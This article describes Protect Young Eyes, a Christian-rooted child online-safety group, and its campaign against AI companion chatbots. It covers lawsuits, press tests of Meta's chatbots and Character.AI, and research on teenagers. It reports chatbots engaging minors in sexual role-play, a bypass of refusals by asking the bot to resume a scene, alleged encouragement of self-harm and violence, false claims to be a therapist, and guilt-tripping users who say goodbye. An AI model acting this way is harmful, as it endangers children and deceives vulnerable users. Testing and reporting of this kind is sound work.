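# Protect Young Eyes and its campaign on AI companion chatbots and children

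## Protect Young Eyes and the first companion chatbot cases, 2015 to 2024

Protect Young Eyes (PYE) is a US organisation that teaches families, schools and churches about the risks children face online, and lobbies for child-safety laws. Chris McKenna, a former consultant and youth ministry director from Michigan, founded it in 2015. Since 2025 PYE has told parents that no child should use AI companions such as Character.AI and Replika, which are chatbots designed or marketed to form a friendship, romance or other emotional bond with the user. It has also called for laws to keep anyone under 18 off them.

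Protect Young Eyes turned to AI companion chatbots after a decade of campaigns about pornography, social media and phones. By then, a Florida mother's lawsuit over her son's death had put Character.AI in the news.

### A church class that became a lobby

In October 2014, McKenna taught an adult Bible study on online pornography, filling in for the regular teacher. According to *The PYE Team*, the history page on Protect Young Eyes' (PYE) website, parents wanted more, so he opened a closed Facebook group for youth ministry families and shared his research on apps there as a PDF. A few months later, a local television station found the research and put him in a week-long series on digital dangers. He bought PYE's web address in April 2015. McKenna sometimes dates PYE's founding to the class instead. In July 2019, he told the US Senate that he had begun PYE five years earlier.

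McKenna's motive is personal and religious. In *Hello! I'm Chris*, an open letter to parents, he writes that he came across pornography as a child, that it plagued him into adulthood, and that he got free of it through a "Holy conviction" and by letting other people see his internet use. AFA Journal, a Christian magazine, described PYE as a ministry in *Protect kids from pornography*. PYE now presents itself more broadly, but churches and church schools remain a large part of its audience. *Parents wish YouTube didn't exist*, a 2025 issue of its newsletter, lists twelve talks, at least nine of them for Christian schools or church bodies. PYE says it spoke to 349 groups of parents, students and professionals in the 2024–2025 school year.

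Besides the talks, PYE publishes app reviews and device setup guides. It also offers a school curriculum, a parent course and a membership community in which McKenna coaches parents. He is a technical adviser to AngelQ AI, whose children's app the newsletter recommends. In 2024 he set up a related non-profit, the Better Tech Project, and became its first president. He explains on his website that demand had grown for "digital discipleship training" for schoolchildren and for help with legislation.

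### Cosmo After Dark

PYE's first national campaign took less than a week. On Friday 18 May 2018, *Cosmopolitan* magazine launched Cosmo After Dark, a weekly series about sex, in the Discover section of Snapchat. Two days later, PYE published *Snapchat Introduces Cosmo After Dark (it’s PORN)*, a blog post with screenshots of the articles. McKenna wrote that he had just spoken to 240 eighth graders at a Michigan school and that roughly 80% had raised their hands to say they used Snapchat regularly. He told readers that parents had no way to turn the channel off.

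*Cosmopolitan* dropped the series on 24 May, after a single edition. PYE says millions of people read its post. According to McKenna's biography, the post pressured Snapchat into removing a channel that "had no parental controls".

Other accounts support only part of this. The fact-checking site Snopes rated the central claim, that the channel carried pornography and would reach 13-year-olds, "Mostly False". The articles were frank about sex but were not pornography, and Snapchat told the site that it restricted them to adults. In the Miami Herald's *Snapchat tried an X-rated story feature called Cosmo after Dark* (2018), a Snapchat spokeswoman added that the age restriction had applied from the start and that *Cosmopolitan*, not Snapchat, had decided to end the feature. The magazine called the only edition a pilot. The feature ended amid a great many complaints, so the outcry probably mattered,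 though nobody can say how much of it began with PYE.

McKenna's post was more careful than his later summary of it. He told parents that the birthday on an account affected which channels appeared, and promised to test this with accounts of different ages over the following days. PYE had therefore published the post before it knew whether a 13-year-old's account could open the channel. But the age restriction depended on the birthday the user had typed in, and the *Herald* conceded that a teenager could register a new account with a false one, a weakness that comes up again with chatbots.

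### The Senate testimony

In 2019 PYE started its Fix App Ratings campaign, and on 9 July that year McKenna testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee. *Protecting Innocence in a Digital World* (2019), the committee's record of the hearing, lists four other witnesses: a prosecutor, a Georgetown law professor, and the heads of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and the Family Online Safety Institute.

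His evidence came largely from test accounts run by PYE, which later tested chatbots the same way. McKenna (2019), in *Testimony of Christopher (Chris) McKenna*, described an Instagram account that his team had set up with two stock photos to imitate an average teenage girl. The team posted two selfies, searched a few hashtags and liked a few pictures. Within a week, he said, dozens of men had sent sexual images and messages, and they continued after the team told them that the girl was "only 12". A test like this can show that such contact happens and how little activity it takes, but not how often it happens to real children. To show how common it was, McKenna cited a poll in which nearly 75% of 2,000 teenagers had received pornographic messages from strangers. According to his endnote, however, a fellow campaigner, Collin Kartchner, had run the poll on his personal Instagram account. People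 who follow an online-safety activist and choose to answer are a poor sample of teenagers.

McKenna asked the senators for a uniform, independent rating system for apps, modeled on the one for video games, because Apple and Google rated apps inconsistently. Apple's store rated Netflix 4+, and Twitter had carried a 4+ rating for a decade. He also asked for safer default settings, which a phone or app would choose based on the age the user gave during set-up. He said that setting up parental controls on an iPhone took more than 30 steps.

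McKenna's website has the figure "20+" beside the words "Senate hearings sparked", and says that his testimony helped draft the EARN IT Act, a bill on online platforms' liability for child sexual abuse material. PYE also calls the session the first congressional hearing on social media safety. The committee's record of that day supports none of these claims. The Benton Institute's *Big Tech Bashed in Senate Hearing On Protecting Kids Online* did note at the time that the committee's chairman, Lindsey Graham, had signaled a follow-on hearing. But many people were pressing Congress on the subject in those years, so the number of later hearings isn't evidence that McKenna's testimony caused them.

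### The device-filter law

Age-based defaults became law in two states. PYE worked on the idea with the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which campaigns against pornography and sexual exploitation and had given PYE an award in 2020.

A first attempt passed in Utah in 2021. PYE says it helped write the bill with NCOSE and a state representative, Susan Pulsipher. The law had little chance to do anything, because the state code marked it "contingently effective", meaning it would take effect only if a further condition was met, and Utah repealed it from the start of 2025.

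The Children's Device Protection Act replaced it. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 104 Children's Device Protection Act* (2024) records a 64–0 vote in the House, a final 24–0 vote in the Senate and the governor's signature on 13 March 2024. Heber Valley Radio's *Child Device Safety Act Goes Into Law* (2025) reported that the law took effect at the start of 2025. A similar act became law in Alabama on 14 May 2025 and took effect on 1 October. McKenna's website gives "Effective Jan 2025" for both states, which is right only for Utah.

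The Alabama Legislature's *SB186* (2025), an example of such a law, covers phones and tablets made on or after 1 June 2025. When someone activates one, the device must ask for the user's age. If the answer is under 18, it must automatically turn on a filter against obscene material, which an adult with the password can turn off. A manufacturer is liable if its device fails to do this and a minor then reaches obscene material, unless the company made a good-faith effort to comply. The state's attorney general can seek up to $5,000 per violation, to a maximum of $50,000. That is a trivial sum for a company the size of Apple, but the attorney general can also ask for a repeat offender to lose its business licence.

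PYE told its newsletter readers in August 2025 that it and NCOSE "wrote and passed" the legislation, and that Apple would turn its filter on by default for all minors' accounts that autumn. Utah's bill history lists Senator Todd Weiler as sponsor and Scott Elder, a legislative attorney, as drafter. It names no outside authors, but such records seldom do. PYE's co-authorship is therefore plausible, but PYE is the only source for it.

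The Alabama act defines obscene material as a visual depiction and requires the filter only in browsers and search engines that the manufacturer owns and controls, so it doesn't cover a sexual text conversation in another company's app. The device also relies on the age the user reports. PYE has since tried to address that problem through the App Store Accountability Act, a family of bills that would require app stores to check users' ages.

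### What makes a chatbot a companion

An AI companion can run on the same kind of language model as a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, which is designed mainly to answer questions and do tasks. In both, the model writes its reply by predicting likely words from the text so far, but the products differ in what the company builds around the model.

A companion app gives the model a character with a name, a history and a way of talking, and the model stays in that character throughout, whereas ChatGPT normally answers as an assistant. The character may be a film hero, a therapist or a girlfriend. The app also stores details from earlier conversations and feeds them back to the model, so the character can ask how yesterday's exam went. Together, the persona and the memory give the user something that feels like a relationship with a past.

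Many companion apps also send unprompted messages, such as a notification in the character's name when the user has been away for a while. General-purpose chatbots mostly wait for a question. Companion apps' replies also tend to mirror the user's mood and offer agreement and affection, whereas a real friend would sometimes disagree, lose interest or be unavailable.

No single feature determines whether a product is a companion chatbot. ChatGPT can remember things too, and people confide in it. PYE's August 2025 newsletter complained that ChatGPT was "starting to feel like a personal friend". The definition depends on the purpose for which a company designs or markets the product, which is harder to prove than the presence of a feature.

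### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide in early 2024. He had been using Character.AI, which former Google engineers founded in 2021, and had become attached to a chatbot modelled on a character from the television series *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. She has called the case the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company over a suicide.

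Garcia alleged that her son's mental health declined severely soon after he began using the app in 2023, and that his relationship with the chatbot drew him away from his family. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbot had engaged him in sexual roleplay, posed as a romantic partner and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she said, the platform had no way to alert an adult. She blamed the chatbot's human-like mannerisms, constant validation of the user's feelings, detailed memory and round-the-clock availability, design features that together come close to defining a companion.

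Much less than this is established. Setzer used the app heavily enough to form an attachment. Clare Duffy reported for CNN, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, that court documents show he was exchanging messages with the chatbot moments before his death. No court decided whether the chatbot encouraged him to die or whether he would have lived without it. The public also doesn't have the whole conversation. Garcia said the company had withheld her son's last messages even from her, saying they were trade secrets.

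The case produced one important ruling on 21 May 2025, when Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward. The defendants had asked her to dismiss the case, partly because they held that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling did not establish that Garcia's account was true. Conway held that Character.AI counts as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that point, though she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive it.

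The product ruling mattered because Garcia relied on strict liability, under which a maker can owe damages for a defective product without proof of carelessness. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), however, quotes the law professor John O. McGinnis, who argues that strict liability could keep useful AI systems off the market because courts see the injury but not the technology's diffuse benefits.

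A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants before any jury heard the case. The terms were not public, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or, with good cause, reopen the case. The last entry in Law360's case timeline, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, dates from late February and shows the settlement still pending while lawyers fought over fees.

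### The Texas complaint of December 2024

Garcia's lawyers filed a second case within two months, on 9 December 2024, in a federal court in Texas. The plaintiffs were two minors identified only by initials, including J.F., an autistic 17-year-old. Bloomberg Government's *Autistic Teen’s Family Says AI Bots Promoted Self-Harm, Murder* (2024) reported the complaint's allegations that Character.AI's chatbots had encouraged J.F. to harm himself and had suggested that he could kill his parents for limiting his screen time. The accusation now included a danger to other people as well as to the user. The lawyers blamed the app's underlying data and design, which they said prioritized "sensational and violent responses".

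These too remained allegations. The defendants' January 2026 settlements extended to four other cases, in Texas, New York and Colorado.

Between Garcia's lawsuit and the Texas filing, Character.AI added a pop-up that directs users to a suicide-prevention hotline when self-harm comes up. In autumn 2025 it stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

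PYE was not a party to either the Florida or the Texas case. Its published timeline runs to July 2024 and has no entry on chatbots. It began testing chatbots and issuing warnings about them in spring 2025.

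## Warnings about Meta AI, Gemini and Character.AI, from spring 2025

PYE began warning about chatbots after several news stories in late April 2025. The Wall Street Journal had tested Meta's chatbots with accounts registered to children, Google was about to make its Gemini chatbot available to young users, and Character.AI was invoking the First Amendment against Megan Garcia's lawsuit. McKenna covered all three in PYE's newsletter *AI is moving quickly. Here's help!* (2025), dated 12 May. He wrote that AI was "insanely out of control" and that it was time for regulation, but he did not call for any particular bill or rule on chatbots.

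According to McKenna, Google told parents on 30 April that Gemini, a general-purpose chatbot, would be on by default for children whose accounts they manage through Family Link, Google's parental-control service. He compared Google to a company that makes "a kind of sharp knife", gives it to every child up to the age of 12, and leaves parents to find it and explain how to use it. In his comparison, some children cut their sandwiches with the knife and others cut themselves. He objected mainly to the default. PYE had campaigned for protective defaults for years, and Google had done the opposite. McKenna's comparison relied on Gemini being dangerous, but he reported no test of it and did not mention what filters, if any, Google applied to children's accounts.

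He did not object to all AI for children. In the same letter, he called AngelQ's app "revolutionary" and disclosed that he was an adviser to the company.

He was less precise about Character.AI, which he accused of claiming that its AI "has First Amendment rights". The company's defence was actually that the amendment protects what chatbots write, an argument that doesn't require software to have rights of its own.

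The newsletter also describes a march on Meta's New York office on 24 April, where McKenna joined more than 100 advocates and "survivor parents". The Heat Initiative, Design It For Us and ParentsTogether led the march, two days before the Journal published its findings. McKenna's short account does not mention chatbots, but at least one organiser was already concerned about them. Common Dreams reported that ParentsTogether Action had issued an advisory about Meta's chatbot that spring.

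### The Journal's tests of Meta's chatbots

The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) began with concerns among Meta employees. Over several months, reporters posed as users of different ages and held hundreds of conversations with the company's chatbots. They tested Meta AI, the assistant built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and companions that users create with Meta's tools. Some of the Instagram accounts were registered as belonging to 13-year-olds.

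Both the assistant and the user-made companions engaged in sexual role-play with supposed minors, and sometimes escalated it. Meta AI did so even when the tester began by giving an age and school grade. It often refused at first or tried to change the subject, but the reporters could regularly overcome this by asking it to return to the previous scene.

Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative, and a spokesman described the scenario as so manufactured that it was "hypothetical". The reporters were trying to make the chatbots fail, so their results don't show how often a real 13-year-old ends up in such a conversation. The spokesman also spoke of people spending "hours" manipulating the products, but a Meta employee had written in an internal note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even with a user who claimed to be 13. Some of the more sexualised user-made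 companions also tried to steer the conversation towards sex themselves.

People familiar with the matter told the Journal that Meta had deliberately loosened its rules. At a hacking contest in 2023, Meta's chatbots were harder to manipulate into misbehaving than their rivals, but they were also duller. Product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset that the team was being too cautious, and the company exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. A spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

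Meta changed its products after the Journal shared its findings. Nusca (2025) noted the changes in Fortune two days after the Journal's report was published, in *Meta's AI chatbots were happy to make things sexual*. Accounts registered to minors could no longer get sexual role-play from Meta AI, and Meta had already decided in late 2024 to bar registered teenagers from user-made companions. But in the Journal's last tests, Meta AI still often engaged in sexual role-play with users who only said in the chat that they were under age, so the protection depended heavily on the birthday registered to the account.

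PYE's summary of the investigation was mostly accurate, but it called the interactions "illegal" as well as inappropriate. The acts in the role-play would be crimes if people committed them, but the Journal did not settle whether the text itself broke any law. PYE also went further than Lauren Girouard-Hallam of the University of Michigan, the one child-development researcher the Journal quoted. She thought unlimited access was risky but said it was too early for a meaningful discussion of how chatbots help or harm children. If companions had a place, she said, it was "in moderation".

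The investigation is cited in the first footnote of a letter to Meta, dated a month later, on the website of the South Carolina Attorney General (2025).

### Meta's written rules

Meta's claim that the Journal had tested a fringe case became harder to defend on 14 August 2025, when Reuters revealed part of the company's internal rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Global News ran the Reuters report in Canada as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rulebook, which was more than 200 pages long. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

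Jeff Horwitz, who reported both the Journal's investigation and this one, told Justin Hendrix of the website Tech Policy Press that Meta's staff and the contractors who moderate content and train its models used the document to decide which outputs were acceptable. It is therefore good evidence of what Meta was prepared to tolerate, though it doesn't show how often children received such replies. The standards also included a caveat that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

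Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on flirting with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the examples were erroneous and contradicted company policy, and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta would not release the revised document.

PYE's August newsletter has the same date as the Reuters report and doesn't mention it. The newsletter warned about companions in general and named Character.AI and Replika, but not Meta's chatbots. It is unclear whether PYE responded to the report later. Others pressed Meta in the following weeks. Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, published its own tests at the end of August and rated Meta's companions unsafe for anyone under 18. In September, Senator Edward Markey (2025) complained to Zuckerberg that Meta had ignored a question he asked two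 years earlier about whether it had studied chatbots' effects on young users.

### PYE's test of Character.AI

PYE ran its own test of the app for *Character.AI*, an undated review on its website. Opening an account required an email address and a date of birth. The app rejected anyone who entered an age below its limit, which PYE gives as 17, but a child could easily get around this. On a phone, the child could delete the app, reinstall it and enter a different birthday with the same email address. On the web, the child could use a second browser.

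The testers then picked some interests from a list, and the app showed them a feed of characters. The first was "Bestfriends Brother", which another user had created, with a picture of a couple kissing. Before the testers had typed anything to it, the character began a romantic story set at a party. In the story, the user is holding an alcoholic drink, catches a boyfriend kissing someone else, and then bumps into the best friend's brother, Ace.

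The testers began the sexual part of the conversation, and PYE acknowledges that they "decided to push the limits". They started a kiss, suggested leaving together, told the chatbot they were very drunk and then tried to initiate sex. The chatbot played along with pet names, praise and sexual promises until it would go no further. PYE emphasises that the testers had not prompted this language, which it calls predatory and grooming.

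"Grooming" usually means that an adult gains a child's trust to abuse the child, often over weeks or months. The word fits poorly for a few minutes of role-play led by the user. However, the chatbot did fail in the test by intensifying a sexual scene with a user who claimed to be drunk, instead of ending it.

Like PYE's 2019 Instagram test, this single session shows that such a conversation could happen within minutes of an ordinary sign-up, but not how often it did. It also can't show what the chatbot would have done if the testers had not pushed, or what other users saw first. PYE's own screenshot of the home page includes Susan B. Anthony and the Wright brothers.

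A bigger difficulty is that PYE gives the account's age only as "17+", while Character.AI said it ran a separate version for users under 18, with stricter filters and fewer characters. If the testers entered 17, those stricter safeguards may have failed. If they entered 18 or more, they were using the adult version, and the test mainly shows that a child could reach it by lying about a birthday. These problems have different remedies, and PYE's description fits both. The Journal avoided this ambiguity in its Meta tests by registering some accounts as 13-year-olds. It also put its findings to Meta, whereas PYE's review contains no reply from Character.AI about the test.

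PYE advises parents to use an app for a week before they allow it, on an account opened with the child's age and gender. It calls this the "7-Day Rule".

The review is also inconsistent about age limits. The summary at the top gives Apple's rating as 18+, but the text below lists 17+ for both Apple's store and the website, and "Teen" for Google's store. Further down, PYE writes that the app admits nobody under 18 and finds it confusing that the company describes a version for teenagers. The review is out of date too, because it treats that version as current and omits Character.AI's decision in autumn 2025 to end open-ended chat for minors.

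PYE rates the app's risk as high for sex and nudity and for language, medium for violence and privacy, and low for predators. The low rating seems inconsistent with a warning about predatory language, but it presumably refers to human strangers, though PYE does not define it. PYE also says the app has no parental controls, because the company's "Parental Insights" only let a parent see how much time a child spends there.

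Protect Young Eyes (PYE) concludes that no AI companion is safe or emotionally healthy for minors. It bases this partly on a test of one character in one app, which can't support a conclusion about every companion on its own. It also relies on how companies design these products and on claims about the adolescent brain.

### What the companies changed

Character.AI was the first to restrict companion chat itself. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). SiliconANGLE (2025) put the number affected at about 10% of 20 million users.

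This gave PYE most of what it wanted from Character.AI, provided the company could tell who was a minor. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported praise from child-safety advocates but also questions about the planned age verification. ParentsTogether found that Character.AI had introduced checks for existing children's accounts but not for new adult ones, so a child could still register with a false age and chat. Minors could also stay on the app without lying about their age, by using a teenage version that Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, describes as having restricted features and a two-hour daily limit.

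*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that after the criticism of summer 2025, Meta promised its chatbots would avoid simulating sexual attraction with minors and would refer them to experts on self-harm. In October, Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with its "AI characters", its name for chatbots with distinct personalities. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) noted that parents would not be able to turn off the Meta AI assistant.

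In January 2026 Meta went further and said it would pause teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version. Fortune's *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* (2026) reported that Meta disclosed this in an update to an old blog post, days before a trial in New Mexico over claims that its platform had exposed children to sexual exploitation. Teenagers could still use the assistant, according to YPulse's *Meta is suspending teen's access to AI characters* (2026). This exception matters because the Journal had got the assistant, too, to engage in sexual role-play, although Meta had since restricted it for teenagers' accounts.

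Meta has since let parents see the general topics a teenager raises with Meta AI, though not the exact messages, according to the online-safety group Internet Matters. Fairplay's *Statement on Meta Allowing Parents to See Topics Their Teens Ask* (2026) objected that Meta was again "putting the burden on parents" instead of building a safe product. McKenna had made much the same complaint about Gemini. In July, when Meta announced alerts for conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fairplay's *Statement on Meta AI Teen Self-Harm Alerts to Supervising Parents* (2026) called on the company to stop designing its chatbots for compulsive use.

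No available evidence links any of these changes to PYE in particular. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) pointed to lawmakers and lawsuits. Meta made its first changes after the Journal sent it test results, and rewrote its rules after Reuters asked about them. PYE was one of many groups adding to the pressure. Its ally NCOSE responded publicly the day after Character.AI's announcement and asked three other companies to follow in *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots* (2025), but it did not make that demand jointly with PYE.

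PYE does not seem to have claimed credit for Meta's pause either. A month after Meta announced it, McKenna discussed Zuckerberg's testimony in a social media trial in Protect Young Eyes' newsletter *Zuck Testifies & AI is Eating School* (2026), but he mentioned neither the pause nor Character.AI. Six months earlier he had announced the change to Apple's filter as "An Apple victory!", so he would probably have mentioned a success with Meta if he had seen one.

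### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI's ban stopped minors from having open-ended chats, but the company kept what they had already written. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), and then offered its platform for sale, including users' conversations. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the data covered more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data also included IP addresses, location-related metadata and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

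The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations. They also objected to the initial bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day before Character.AI selected it. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge made Character.AI name the backer, Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

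Smirks and Pangs won the auction. Character.ai's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), put the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

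Character.AI also promised not to transfer under-18 accounts or their associated data to Smirks and Pangs. That meets part of the attorneys general's demand. But a child who registered with an adult's birthday may count as an adult in the company's records. The promise also does not clearly cover someone who used the app at 16 and has since turned 18, although the attorneys general had asked for protection of chats that users created as minors, whatever their age now. In its announcement, the company did not commit to deleting the children's data it keeps. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026.

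## The August 2025 guide for parents and the evidence behind it

Protect Young Eyes makes its fullest case against AI companions in *AI Companions are Powerful. Here’s Your Complete Guide*, published on 13 August 2025. The guide relies mainly on an argument about how adolescents develop.

PYE starts with attachment, quoting Jim Winston, a clinical psychologist and friend, who says that connecting to others is "as strong a feeling as hunger to the adolescent brain". It says that teenagers' emotional and reward systems are highly active while the part of the brain that handles judgement and impulse control is still developing, so feelings can outweigh careful reasoning. Companions answer at any hour and validate whatever the user feels, which PYE argues can overstimulate the brain's dopamine pathways and create "dependency-like patterns", until friends and family seem less rewarding than the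 app. It compares companions to "a high-sugar diet for the mind". It adds that teenagers who get used to a relationship without friction may come to expect the same from people and lose their tolerance for conflict.

PYE words most of this as a possibility, using "can", "may" and "if overused", but a few lines later it states as fact that companion apps increase teenagers' loneliness, anxiety and stress. The evidence supports the cautious wording much better. PYE answers "No" to the question of whether companion apps are safe for kids, and it calls on policymakers and companies to keep minors off them.

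### How many teenagers use companions

PYE says that 72% of teenagers "actively use" AI companions. In *AI Companions are Dangerous*, a newsletter promoting the guide, McKenna wrote that 72% use them "regularly". Both statements misreport the Common Sense Media survey in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), which found that 72% had used a companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily.

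NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, ran the survey in April and May 2025 with 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17. It drew 719 of them from a panel recruited at random and 341 from an opt-in panel, then weighted the answers to match the US population. The margin of error was 4.2 percentage points. The sample is respectable and far better than that of the Instagram poll McKenna presented to the Senate in 2019.

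The definition of a companion is a bigger problem. Robb and Mann described companions to the teenagers as "digital friends or characters" and named Character.AI and Replika, but they also counted ChatGPT and Claude when someone used them as companions. PYE's guide distinguishes ChatGPT from companions but cites a figure that partly includes it. Some teenagers may also have counted ordinary homework help. Klein (2025) reported in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, for Education Week, that Robb himself wondered about this because the figure was so high, but still thought that a lot of children were probably using companions.

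PYE accurately reports the reasons teenagers gave for using companions, but those reasons only partly fit its account of a craving for attachment. Among the 758 users, who could each pick up to three reasons, 30% chose entertainment and 28% chose curiosity about the technology. Fewer chose constant availability (17%) or freedom from judgement (14%), and 6% said a companion helped them feel less lonely. The loneliness figure could be too low, since teenagers may be reluctant to admit to loneliness in a survey.

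The guide leaves out the survey's more reassuring results. Among users, 80% spent more time with friends than with companions, and 6% spent less. Thirty-nine percent said they had practised social skills with a companion and then used them in real life, most often how to start a conversation. But a third of users had discussed something important or serious with a companion instead of a person, and about a third had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did.

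Like PYE, Common Sense Media concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. It based this chiefly on its own tests of the apps, which produced sexual material and dangerous advice. In *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), its press release for the survey, the group backed legislation to ban companions for minors.

### The adolescent brain

PYE's claim that judgement matures later than emotion has good support. Prinstein (2025), chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association (APA), gave a Senate subcommittee a similar account in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*. He said that brain regions tied to emotion and social reward mature rapidly at the onset of puberty, while the prefrontal cortex does not fully mature until the mid-twenties. He called the result "all gas pedal and weak brakes". Much of the research he cited concerns adolescents' reactions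 to their peers and to social media, so applying it to chatbots requires an inference, though a reasonable one. It also does not explain why the line should fall at 18, since Prinstein counts adolescence as running from about 10 to 25, which would put a 20-year-old user at risk as well.

In its Character.AI review, Protect Young Eyes illustrates the same argument with a picture of the "triune brain", which pairs a reptilian brain with the question "Am I safe?", a limbic system with "Am I Loved?" and a neocortex with the question of what it can learn. The neuroscientist Paul MacLean developed this model in the 1960s. It holds that evolution stacked new layers on top of a reptile's brain, and specialists in brain evolution have since rejected it. Reptiles have counterparts of both the limbic structures and the cortex, and human emotion and reasoning depend on networks that cross the supposed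 layers. The mistake doesn't undermine PYE's argument, which depends only on the difference in timing.

The dopamine claim is harder to defend. Dopamine helps the brain learn which actions bring rewards, which can include attention or praise. But the same system responds to food, music and a friend's joke, so a dopamine response to a chatbot would not show that it was addictive. PYE names no study that measured dopamine in people using companion chatbots, and "overstimulate" implies a known safe level, which nobody has established.

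PYE also tells parents that the APA has issued a health advisory on AI and adolescents, but doesn't say what the APA concluded. According to UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails* (2025), the advisory came out on 3 June 2025 and describes the effects of AI on adolescents as nuanced and complex. The APA does share PYE's worry about false intimacy. Gallagher (2025), in *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being*, quotes the advisory's warning that young people will probably trust AI characters too readily and be easily swayed by them, especially those that pose as friends or mentors.

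Prinstein summarized the advisory as saying mainly that AI systems designed for adults are inappropriate for young people, who need safeguards suited to their development. A company could in principle meet that demand by redesigning its product, whereas PYE wants minors kept off AI companions altogether. But Prinstein agreed with PYE that the problem is urgent, and told the senators they did not need to wait for long-term studies before acting.

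### Does constant validation draw teenagers in?

The best evidence on this point comes from an experiment with children of the relevant age. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two short conversations about a pupil whose ideas had been ignored by classmates. In one, the chatbot talked like a friend and promised always to listen. In the other, it gave similar advice but said that AI has no feelings. Among the children who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 66.8% chose the friendly version and 13.8% the plain one. Parents chose the plain one about twice as often as their children did.

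The children also felt emotionally closer to the friendly chatbot, rating it 3.62 out of 5 compared with 2.83 for the other version. They trusted it more too, but did not find it significantly more helpful. Since every child read both versions in random order, the difference in style probably caused the difference in ratings. But the children only read the conversations, so the experiment can't show whether months of talking to such a chatbot would make anyone dependent on it.

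Kim and colleagues also found that children who chose the friendly chatbot had worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who chose the plain one. This is a correlation, and the family problems presumably predated the 15-minute survey. It fits the view that companions appeal most to children who are already struggling. The result also suggests making chatbots talk less like friends, a remedy that PYE's guide doesn't consider.

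Some companies do the reverse. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps. Five of them emotionally manipulated users who tried to say goodbye, for example by making them feel guilty for leaving. These tactics significantly increased engagement in a sample of the general population.

### Loneliness and dependence

PYE's last step, from validation to dependence and loneliness, is where the evidence is most divided. Nearly all the stronger studies also used adults.

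Three randomised experiments come closest to showing cause. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. This counts against the idea that companions are addictive by nature, but the participants were paid adults with an average age of 34, and three weeks is a short time to form a dependence. Within the chatbot group, seeing the chatbot as more human was correlated with reporting a greater effect on one's social life.

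The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports an experiment there with 296 first-semester students, the closest in age to the teenagers PYE is concerned about. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. This supports PYE's view that a companion chatbot is a poor substitute for a friend, but not the claim that companion chatbots make teenagers lonelier.

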